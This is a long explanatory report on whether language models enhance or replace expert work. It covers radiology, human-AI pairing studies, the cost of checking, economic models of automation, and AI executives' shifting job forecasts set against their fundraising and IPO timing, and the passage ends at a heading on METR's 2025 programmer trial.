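# Do language models enhance expert work or replace it? Company claims compared with the evidence

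## What it means to enhance or replace expert work

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text or code on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought them to the general public in late 2022, and professionals now use them to write software, draft contracts, summarise medical records and check accounts. Many newer models run as agents, which means that a person sets a goal and the model works through the steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser, without a prompt for each step. Several companies that build the models have predicted that they will replace a great many of the people who trained for years to do this kind of work and earn their living from it. Others expect the models mostly to make skilled people more productive.

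The same facts can be cited as evidence of enhancement or of replacement, depending on how the terms are defined. Enhancement here means that an expert produces more or better work by using a model and is still needed for that work. Replacement means that a model does work that someone would otherwise have paid a person to do. Either can happen to a task (one piece of work, such as reading a scan), a job (the set of tasks one person does) or an occupation (everyone who does that kind of job).

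| Level | Enhancement | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The expert does it faster or better with the model, and the model alone would do it worse | The model does it and the expert no longer does |
| Job | The expert gets through more or better work overall, and the employer still needs the expert | The employer no longer needs anyone in the post |
| Occupation | Its members produce more or better work, and customers buy enough of it to keep them employed | Fewer people work in it than would have without the models |

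When a language model enhances a job, it often does so by taking over some of the tasks. A lawyer, for example, can handle more cases if she no longer has to read every document herself. We can therefore infer very little about how many lawyers there will be from the fact that a model can read the documents.

### Radiology

Radiologists read medical images, and a famous forecast hangs over their occupation. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five to ten years deep learning would do the work better, as CNN recalls in *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers*. (Deep learning is the family of methods to which language models also belong.)

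He had a point about the task. Software now drafts reports, alerts doctors to urgent images and finds abnormalities, sometimes better than trained radiologists do, according to Smithsonian Magazine. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the economist Alex Imas and a co-author (2026), puts the number of radiology tools with US regulatory approval at more than 870. But the job has survived. When software does the routine sorting, a radiologist can spend the time saved on integrative diagnosis, as Joshua Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, calls it in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, or on talking to the physicians who ordered the scan.

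The number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026), and hospitals cannot find enough of them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects further growth of 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Hinton explained in 2025 that he had been speaking purely about image analysis, which is one task in radiology, but his advice to stop training people applied to the whole occupation.

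The software could have slowed hiring without the headcount showing it. The specialists who spoke to CNN said demand was rising because of heavier use of imaging and an ageing population, and without the software hospitals might have hired even more radiologists. Many of these tools are also narrow image-reading programs, which do much less of the job than a general model might.

### Expert alone, model alone, expert with model

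Researchers who test whether a model helps experts usually compare a group working alone with a group using the model. The difference between the groups in speed, quantity or quality is the uplift from having access to the model. A positive uplift can mean either that the model enhanced the experts' work or that the model did the work and the experts passed it on.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that shows how this happens. Online crowdworkers, who were not experts, sorted real hotel reviews from fake ones and classified pictures of birds. They were shown an answer from a text or image classifier, a simpler kind of AI than a language model. The interface, the pool of participants and the classifier's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

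| Share of correct answers | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |

The first and last rows show that working with the AI improved people's results by 9 points with the birds and 14 points with the reviews. The middle row shows that the pair also beat the AI alone with the birds. With the reviews, where people gained more from the AI, their involvement made the result four points worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who know less than the machine are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

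"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" defines augmentation as a person working with AI doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the pair doing better than either the person or the AI alone. Only synergy shows that the person adds something to the measured result, which enhancement requires. The paper reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of them with older kinds of AI, and on average found augmentation but no synergy.

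In a follow-up study of generative AI, which includes language models, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But experimenters had also tested the AI alone in only 171 of the comparisons. In those, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The remaining comparisons, more than nine-tenths of the total, cannot be used to distinguish enhancement from substitution because they lack a test of the AI alone.

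The negative average deserves some caution. The 171 comparisons may differ from the rest, which would distort the average (a selection effect). AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The review also probably covers few of the newest models, because it excluded preprints and peer review is slow.

In the 2024 review, pairs performed 0.46 standard deviations better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and 0.54 worse when it was the AI. If the same holds for experts, a model that enhances their work this year could improve until it performs better without them. Pairs in the 2026 review came closer to synergy when they divided the sub-tasks between them. Some pairs do achieve synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after seeing the recommendation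 of a conventional optimisation program. Those who also had a language model's advice scored about 10% higher than the person without the language model or the language model without the person, whichever scored higher.

Even a complete comparison doesn't settle the employer's decision. An expert who improves on the model by 2% may cost far more than the improvement is worth. But law or safety may require a human decision even where the model alone scores higher.

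### What checking costs

An expert who hands a task to a model has to describe it, read what comes back and redo the work if it is no good. The expected time is

**time with the model = prompting + checking + (chance of failure × time by hand)**

Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes to do a task by hand, and has to do it by hand whenever the model fails. If prompting takes 5 minutes, checking takes 15 and the model fails 40% of the time, the task takes 5 + 15 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 minutes on average, 27% less than by hand. If checking takes 30 minutes and the model fails 60% of the time, the average is 5 + 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 71 minutes, 18% more than by hand. The model saves time only when prompting and checking together take less than the model's chance of success multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. That limit is 36 minutes in the first case, where prompting and checking take 20, and 24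 minutes in the second, where they take 35.

The formula follows one in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, except that *GDPval* counts the model's running time instead of the time spent prompting. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5, released in 2025, finished about 90 times as fast as a person, and graders preferred its work to the professional's in 39% of cases. When the researchers added the time to review every attempt and redo the rest, the speedup fell to 1.12-fold. The older GPT-4o, whose work was preferred 12.5% of the time, had a speedup of 0.87-fold, which means the expert lost time by using it.

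Newer models fail less often, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of how much that helps. With GPT-5's speed and the same review time, the expert would be about twice as fast at a success rate of 80% and 3.6 times as fast at 100%. Any further gain would have to come from faster or less thorough checking, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on it.

The calculation underestimates the models in some respects. An expert would often fix a flawed draft instead of starting again, would get faster at reviewing, and would have had to review a colleague's work too. But it also overestimates them, because it assumes that the reviewer notices every failure and ignores the extra harm from catastrophic ones. Graders judged roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and recommendations of fraud.

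Prompting and checking times vary widely in practice. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured how much text passed between users and models in travel-planning sessions whose results had the same top quality rating. The longest session used about 70 times as much text as the shortest. People may also misjudge how much time AI takes or saves. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed they were 20% faster. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to investigate every finding and decide whether it is real.

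One way to reduce the time people spend checking a model's work is to check it less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who lets a model fetch the data, analyse them and draft the report, and then checks only the report. The model may need several attempts to get every step right, and the data scientist has to check each attempt, so the expected human time is the length of one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

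In their numerical example, the model's success rates on three steps are 95%, 30% and 90%. A firm that assigned each step separately to whoever needed less time would give the first two to a person, at 25 and 6 units of time, and the third to the model, for a total of 35.4. Giving the model all three, with a single 4-unit check at the end, takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. So a firm can save time by handing over even a step that the model usually gets wrong, if the model is well suited to the steps on either side. This is the economic case for agents, and it depends heavily on the final check, which has to expose a mistake made anywhere in the chain and take no longer than checking the last step alone. That seems optimistic when the mistake is a bad data source buried under a well-written report.

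### From one task to the number of jobs

Suppose now that the model does a share *s* of the job without using any human time. Each unit of output then takes only 1 − *s* of the hours it used to, so output per person is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half of the job doubles output, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was describing the 90% case when he said that everyone would then do the remaining 10%. The model does not speed up those remaining tasks, so they are the bottleneck that limits total output.

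Checking also limits the gain. If the expert spends 20% of the original time checking the automated part, each unit takes 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the original time, and the gain falls from tenfold to 3.3-fold. In GDPval, the share was even higher: review took 27% of the time needed to do the task by hand.

Whether a tenfold rise in productivity means fewer workers depends on how much more of the product people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls to a tenth of its original level, sales grow by a factor of 10^*e*. Each worker now makes ten times as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of 10^*e* ÷ 10, or 10^(*e* − 1).

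| Elasticity *e* | Employment after a tenfold gain | Employment after a 3.3-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% of the old level | 55% |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 316% | 183% |

Imas and his co-author give a simple example. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, then learn to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs. If the lower price raises demand to several hundred a day, the firm hires more workers. The second outcome resembles the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. More efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal because engines became worth using in many new places.

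The formula assumes that elasticity stays the same even when the price falls to a tenth of its original level, although few people want ten times as many divorces or tax returns. It also assumes that wages don't change, that the model costs nothing, and that nothing else shifts demand, as ageing has in radiology. Its most important assumption is that the price falls as far as labour cost does. If labour makes up only half of the price and the other costs don't change, a tenfold productivity gain lowers the price by just 45%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise only about 2.5-fold, and employment drops to about a quarter of its old level. Using Jevons to predict more jobs therefore requires evidence both that demand is elastic and that customers will see the savings.

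### Two views of partial automation

All of this assumes that each unit of output requires a fixed amount of the remaining work. Economists have two main approaches to what happens to that work, and they lead to different expectations for an expert who has lost half her tasks to a model.

The first is the task model in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. This displacement effect reduces labour's share of income and the demand for workers. Two other effects work against it. Higher productivity can raise demand for the work people still do, and new tasks appear at which people are better, which is called the reinstatement effect. *Automation and New Tasks* attributes the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before 2019 partly to faster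 displacement, especially in manufacturing, and partly to weaker reinstatement. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) sum up automation in models of this type as "first-order bad, second-order okay" for labour.

The alternative comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on the "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer multiplied the quality levels of the production steps, whereas other economists had added them. If ten steps each go right 99% of the time, the product is sound about 90% of the time; at 95% per step, that falls to about 60%. One bad step can ruin the whole product, and improving one step makes every other step more valuable.

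Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed working day among several tasks. When a machine does one of them, she spends the freed hours on the others and does them better. For example, if a lawyer spends four hours on document review and four on strategy, and quality rises in proportion to time, then handing the review to a model gives her eight hours for strategy and doubles its quality. Since the two qualities multiply, the overall result improves as long as the model reviews documents more than half as well as she did. Her work is then worth more, and her pay can go up.

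The two models differ on partial automation. In the task model, each automated task hurts workers at first, and they depend on higher demand or new tasks to make up for it. In the O-ring model, automating some tasks can itself raise the value of the person who does the rest. This difference matters for measures of exposure, which estimate how much of an occupation's work current language models could do or speed up. The best-known estimate, from 2023, is that language models could affect at least half of the tasks of about 19% of US workers. Gans and Goldfarb argue that if tasks depend on one another, as Kremer supposed, adding up exposed tasks overstates how many people will be displaced.

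The O-ring argument's assumption about time is weak. A second four hours on strategy is unlikely to be as useful as the first four, and once extra care stops improving the work, either the lawyer takes on more cases or her firm needs fewer lawyers. The argument also concerns the value of each worker, not the number employed. As Gans acknowledges, that number still depends on demand, and lawyers with 90% of their work automated might simply have less to do. He expects freed attention to help mainly where judgement is the bottleneck, as in medicine, management and professional services, and expects more direct displacement in clerical work.

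The O-ring view also suggests that workers have more to fear late in the automation of their jobs than midway through. Imas and his co-author ask when a firm would spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves only some of a worker's time if nineteen other tasks still need her, but it saves her whole salary if the task is the last one. They therefore worry more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight. A reader commented under their essay that consultants are at risk too, because even after years of becoming more valuable, they would face firms with every reason to automate their remaining tasks quickly once a model could do most of them. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes a similar pattern with a different cause. In its account, workers keep doing some automatable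 tasks because the practice makes them better at the tasks no machine can do, so automating the first few tasks in a related group barely changes output, while automating the rest changes it much more.

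## What AI companies have said about replacing workers, and when

Many of the best-known forecasts about whole occupations come from executives at the companies that sell the models. Those companies marketed language models first as assistants and then as employees. In 2025 some of their chief executives warned of heavy job losses, and in the spring of 2026 two of the most prominent sounded much calmer. Over the same years the companies raised very large sums, first from private investors and then, in Anthropic's case, from the stock market. Critics have cited this fundraising as the motive for both the alarm of 2025 and the reassurance of 2026. That explanation needs testing because it has been applied to opposite statements.

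### From copilot to employee

In March 2023 Microsoft announced an assistant for Word, Excel and its other office programs. It named the assistant Copilot, which implies that a person is still in control. It later set the price for businesses at $30 per user per month. Charging per user gives Microsoft a reason to want its customers to keep their staff, because a business that cuts jobs needs fewer licences.

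Some companies already expected AI to do more than assist workers. In the same month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that most or all knowledge work "may be automatable in the not-too-distant future", though it said its whole picture might be wrong. Since 2018, OpenAI's charter had defined the company's goal as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

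In 2024, companies began to market AI products as workers. In March the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an agent that writes code, as "the first AI software engineer". By Cognition's own figures, Devin solved about 14% of a sample of real programming problems without help, which was far better than earlier systems but too low for a human engineer to keep the job. Today's agents do much better. Cognition also called Devin a teammate whose work engineers would review. Late in 2024 Artisan, whose software finds sales prospects and writes to them, put up billboards in San Francisco with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, explained that he wanted attention, and the company continued to hire people.

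Planned prices also began to move towards salaries. In March 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI executives had told investors about plans for agents costing from $2,000 a month, for well-paid professionals, to $20,000 a month, for doctorate-level research. The top price comes to $240,000 a year, as much as 667 Copilot licences. It invites comparison with a researcher's salary, although a laboratory with twenty researchers might also pay it for a tool that made each of them somewhat better. The plans were presented to investors, and a company that can sell to payroll budgets as well as software budgets has a far larger market.

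### The warnings of 2025 and early 2026

On 28 May 2025 Axios published an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He said AI's makers had a duty to be honest about what was coming.

Later accounts often leave out details of Amodei's forecast. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) says he claimed that AI could eliminate 50% of white-collar jobs, a much larger group than the entry-level jobs in his forecast. The forecast's five-year window, counted from the interview, ends in May 2030, so it had not failed when journalists began to write about its withdrawal.

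Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made milder statements in June 2025. "A lot of jobs will go away," he said on his brother's podcast, but he added that people had always been good at finding new things to do and that he did not expect that to change. In an essay that month, *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear while the world became rich enough to consider new policies. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said publicly that the company had no evidence for Amodei's forecast. OpenAI was therefore already more hopeful than Anthropic in 2025, and Altman's position changed less over the following year than the word "reversal" suggests.

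In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In February, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. This is the most testable of the forecasts because its outer deadline is August 2027. However, it concerns tasks, and the example of radiology suggests that automating tasks leaves much uncertain about jobs.

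### The change of tone

In May 2026 Amodei described a milder outcome, saying that once AI had automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10%. He also suggested that cheaper AI could create new demand for workers. But he was describing a stage when the last 10% still needs a person, and his earlier warning could still come true after that.

Altman went further on 26 May, when he spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. According to *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, he said that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong".

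He cited no employment figures. He had changed his mind partly because of an experiment in which he let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails under the label "Sam's AI". He found that people care about dealing with a person, and went back to answering some of the messages himself. This is weak evidence about the labour market, because people who write to the head of OpenAI want his attention in particular, and few customers feel the same about whoever processes their insurance claim. His host, the Commonwealth Bank, was one of the companies that had announced they were replacing some jobs with AI.

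Altman also said that the risk had been real enough to discuss and that "it still may" come about. But he no longer expected the kind of jobs apocalypse that "some of the companies in our space" talk about. Amodei was the rival best known for talking about it, so the remark distinguished OpenAI from a competitor as well as correcting a forecast.

Amodei's change is harder to date. In an interview published on 16 May, the same month as his remark about the remaining 10%, he predicted that fast economic growth and high unemployment would arrive together. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO警告：AI将导致高GDP增长与高失业率并存的社会新常态* (2026) notes that he had recorded it in January, so the publication dates make him seem alarmed and reassuring within weeks. In June he was defending the warnings again. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) describes his reply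 to people who thought he was frightening the public to sell a product. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, was one of his critics and called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous".

The table sets these statements beside what each company was raising or selling.

| Date | Statement | Funding or listing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft launches Copilot | Listed since 1986; had just announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI |
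| March 2024 | Cognition launches Devin as an engineer | $21 million round announced with the product |
| Late 2024 | Artisan: "Stop Hiring Humans" | Raised $25 million the following April |
| May 2025 | Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March and $13 billion in September |
| June 2025 | Altman: many jobs will go and people will find new things to do | OpenAI had announced a $40 billion round in March |
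| February 2026 | Suleyman: most white-collar tasks automated within 12 to 18 months | Microsoft already listed |
| May 2026 | Amodei: people do the remaining 10% | Anthropic raised $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion |
| 26 May 2026 | Altman: "delighted to be wrong" | OpenAI preparing a confidential filing for a listing |
| June 2026 | Amodei defends his warnings | Anthropic had filed a confidential draft on 1 June |
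| October 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus lists job displacement as a risk | Shares began trading on 19 November |

Almost every row in the table involves money, but a statement's closeness to a funding round proves little when a company is nearly always raising money. Anthropic closed rounds in March and September 2025 and in February and May 2026, so anything Amodei said in that period fell within about three months of one. His May 2025 warning came almost exactly halfway between two rounds, although talks with investors do begin before a round closes.

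### What a company may say before it lists

Securities law gives executives another reason to be careful what they say in the months before their company lists its shares, which lawyers call the quiet period. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Until the filing is public, the company may not offer its shares to the general public, and the SEC treats almost any publicity that could raise demand for the shares as a possible offer. In 2004, Google's founders gave an interview to Playboy that appeared shortly before the company listed, and Google had to reprint it in its prospectus.

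Anthropic's (2026) notice announcing its draft S-1 on 1 June shows how little a company can safely publish at this stage. In two short paragraphs, Anthropic says that it has submitted a draft, may go public after the SEC reviews it, and has not set the number of shares or the price. A company in this position may keep publishing ordinary factual information for its customers, but the SEC rule that protects such publicity does not cover forecasts. Companies that are already listed have more freedom. A similar rule covers their forecasts, and Congress has also protected them from some lawsuits over predictions that come with proper warnings, but it did not extend this protection to initial public offerings. Suleyman could therefore speculate about 2027 at less legal risk than Amodei or Altman.

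Lawyers' advice is a poor explanation for an executive's reassurances about jobs, because "there will be no jobs apocalypse" is as much a forecast as a warning that there will be one. Such advice could explain why an executive fell silent, but Amodei was still arguing in public about job losses ten days after the confidential filing.

Once the shares are on sale, buyers can sue the company over a materially false statement in the S-1 without proving that it meant to deceive them. Fraud law also covers what private companies tell private investors, but it generally requires intent or recklessness. An honest forecast that turns out wrong is not fraud, but a false claim about what a product already does can be. US authorities have pursued several companies for AI washing, which means falsely presenting something as the work of AI.

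Presto Automation, a listed company, sold voice software that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had claimed to eliminate the need for human order-takers, although the vast majority of orders still needed human help. Presto settled without a fine. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, the rate of automation was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

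In both cases, hidden workers were doing the work that AI had supposedly taken over. Investigators could establish this by checking who handled the orders. They cannot check a prediction about entry-level jobs in 2030 in the same way, so the law constrains claims about automated products far more than claims about the economy.

### What Anthropic told its investors about work

In its S-1, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic promises to help "bring forth an age of miracles" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), written a month earlier about a draft, describes a bet that AI will transform the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did.

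Anthropic's IPO filing lists job losses among its 69,800 words of risk factors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic treats them, like the other harms it lists, as something that might become a cost to Anthropic. Risk factors warn buyers about threats to their investment, so the inclusion of job displacement shows that the company's lawyers consider it a danger to the business. It does not show how many jobs the company expects to disappear.

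Companies say less about the experts who are supposed to check the models. According to Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University who compiles a register of harms from AI, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions that people who depend on it may lose skills. Anthropic does acknowledge that human oversight can fail under pressure to raise productivity. Chakravorti wants companies to disclose who checks the output and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. He argues that sellers can exaggerate productivity gains by leaving out the cost of checking. He is promoting his own register in the article, but his point about checking is consistent with OpenAI's figures in GDPval, where review time cancelled most of the speedup.

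Anthropic is more forthcoming about its own workforce. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts its revenue per employee at $6.6 million, slightly below Nvidia's. This figure doesn't prove that the models have replaced staff, because Anthropic spends heavily on computing power, and a company whose main input is machinery would have high revenue per employee whether people or models wrote its code.

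Anthropic could grow enormously without replacing anything like half of its customers' junior staff. Half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and according to Fried those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter of 2026. At 0.1%, a company with yearly expenses of $10 billion, a third of them wages, would pay Anthropic $10 million, or about 0.3% of its payroll. If Anthropic's share grew tenfold, the bill would still be only 3% of payroll, which the company could recover by employing 3% fewer people or by keeping everyone and getting slightly more out of them. Investors therefore did not need to believe Amodei's forecast to find the shares attractive.

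Anthropic's IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares closed 17% higher on the first day.

### Did investors want a different message?

In 2025 critics argued that Amodei's predictions about replacing workers were advertising, because a product that can replace a worker can sell for close to a worker's wage. Anthropic had already told investors, in a fundraising pitch that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, that its models could begin to automate large portions of the economy.

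In 2026 the suspicion was instead that AI companies were playing down job losses to reassure investors, because frightened voters might demand taxes and restrictions that shareholders would dislike. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* discussed the softer tone alongside the companies' approaching stock market listings and quoted Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast on communications, as saying "It's part fundraising." The two companies may also have been competing for the same money. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) cites analysts who thought investors might not want to buy into two huge AI listings at once.

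Either version may be true. But if alarm and reassurance both count as evidence of salesmanship, nothing an executive says could count as evidence against it. A fair test would be whether executives also spoke when it didn't benefit them, such as by giving a warning before they had anything to sell, or repeating one when silence would have been safer.

Some of Amodei's statements are not what a chief executive would say if he were trying only to reassure future shareholders. *Amodei Video Games for AI Job Losses* (Thakker, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that, while still at OpenAI, he floated the idea of immersive video games for people who lost their jobs to AI. The story is second-hand, but if it is right, he was worried about joblessness before Anthropic existed. In the 2025 Axios interview he also proposed a levy on AI companies' revenue to help people who lost out, and admitted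 that this was against his own interest. By June 2026, with a listing under way, he had called for a freeze on AI development, according to The News International.

Mowshowitz offers some evidence for the investor explanation. He thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could in its S-1 and considerably played down the dangers of its technology. But he was writing mostly about catastrophic risks, and Anthropic still told investors that its technology could threaten human existence. The shares sold above their planned price range despite that warning, so investors evidently needed little reassurance, although neither Amodei nor Altman could have known that in May.

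Amodei's statements since the listing are consistent with both views. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported his warning about entry-level work six days after trading began, as we would expect if he had softened his message until the shares were sold. But such articles often recycle older remarks, and Amodei was still issuing warnings in June, so he was not resuming them in November.

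A coming share offering cannot be the only reason executives sound reassuring about jobs, because some at companies that listed long ago do too. If it were, they should have sounded more worried than Altman, as Suleyman did in February. But Huang has consistently said he expects AI to make employees more efficient without changing the number of jobs. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* recalls interviews with Aaron Levie of the software company Box, who argued that the "last mile" of human labour will resist automation, and James Manyika of Google, who explained why a task is much easier to automate than a job.

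All of these people have a stake in the question. Nvidia sells the chips, and Box charges many of its customers per user, so Box earns more when those customers keep their staff. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, has argued since at least late 2025 that fears of mass unemployment are overblown, and Rogelberg presents the events of 2026 as proving Solomon right. But Goldman led Anthropic's offering, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, and held the same role in the planned listings of SpaceX and OpenAI.

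### Missing evidence and public hostility

Altman's own, simpler explanation is that he expected to see damage by 2026 and did not. His reading of the data has support, including at Anthropic, the company most associated with the alarm. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Rogelberg also cites the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed.

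This explains why Altman could make his claims, but it explains less well why he made them in May 2026. The Yale researchers had published much the same finding in October 2025, before Suleyman's forecast and Amodei's January interview. Perhaps another half-year without a visible effect changed his mind. The lack of an effect so far supports only his narrower claim, that the losses had not yet come. To predict that they will not come, he needs an argument about future models. He argued instead that people want to deal with other people, which seems more relevant to therapists than to accounts clerks.

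The missing data are also a poor explanation for Amodei's remark about the remaining 10%, which was a theoretical point about how jobs adjust that he could have made in 2025. He had also set 2030 as the deadline for his prediction.

Public hostility is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. Axios dates the softer language to a time of growing consumer anger at AI, and an executive who reads that he is about to destroy people's livelihoods has good reason to say something kinder, whether or not he has shares to sell. Amodei says in EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (December 2026) that employment risks could slow the introduction of AI in the United States. If he is right, public anger about jobs is also a commercial problem, so an executive who responds to it is also responding to investors.

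The companies' stated reasons for the early warnings also deserve some weight. Altman says he saw a real risk and thought people should discuss it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that society has to prepare for the outcomes it expects, even if it would prefer slower progress. In the January interview, Amodei asked for better real-time statistics on AI's economic effects and for governments to spread the gains. Such a warning can be sincere and still turn out wrong, and it may do so because governments acted on it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted by Axios, describes the opposite effect. She says that an executive who claims everyone will use AI for everything is trying to get people to act in ways that make it true. An employer who stops training juniors because Amodei expects half of their jobs to vanish would help fulfil the forecast before any model was good enough to justify it.

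By May 2026, Altman had two reasons to soften his predictions about replacing workers. Evidence for them was missing, and his company was approaching a stock market listing. We can't tell from the public record which reason influenced him. Amodei changed his position less than the headlines suggested. He added a hopeful account of partial automation but continued to warn about job losses.

OpenAI's own share offering, which Parekh now expects in 2027, should be a better test of the investor explanation, because the jobs data may by then conflict with the sellers' interests. The explanation will look much stronger if entry-level employment falls sharply while Altman stays reassuring, and weaker if he starts warning again while OpenAI has shares to sell. Suleyman's 18-month period ends in August 2027.

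## Experiments with experienced programmers

Programmers adopted language models earlier than most professions. They also keep their work in systems that record who changed what and when, so researchers can check claims of faster work against those records. Results range from a 19% slowdown to a near-tripling of coding activity. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tools improved greatly between 2022 and 2026 and researchers measured different things, from minutes per task to finished products.

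### The early Copilot trials

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant, became generally available in June 2022. (It is separate from the Copilot that Microsoft sells for its office programs.) It originally suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed, much as a phone suggests the next word.

Many claims about AI and productivity are still based on two trials of GitHub Copilot, both summarised in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues reported that programmers with Copilot wrote a basic web server 55.8% faster than a control group. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues tested Copilot on ordinary work, in field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that developers with access to it completed about 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is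 All You Need* (2026), most of that gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing measurable.

### METR's trial of 2025

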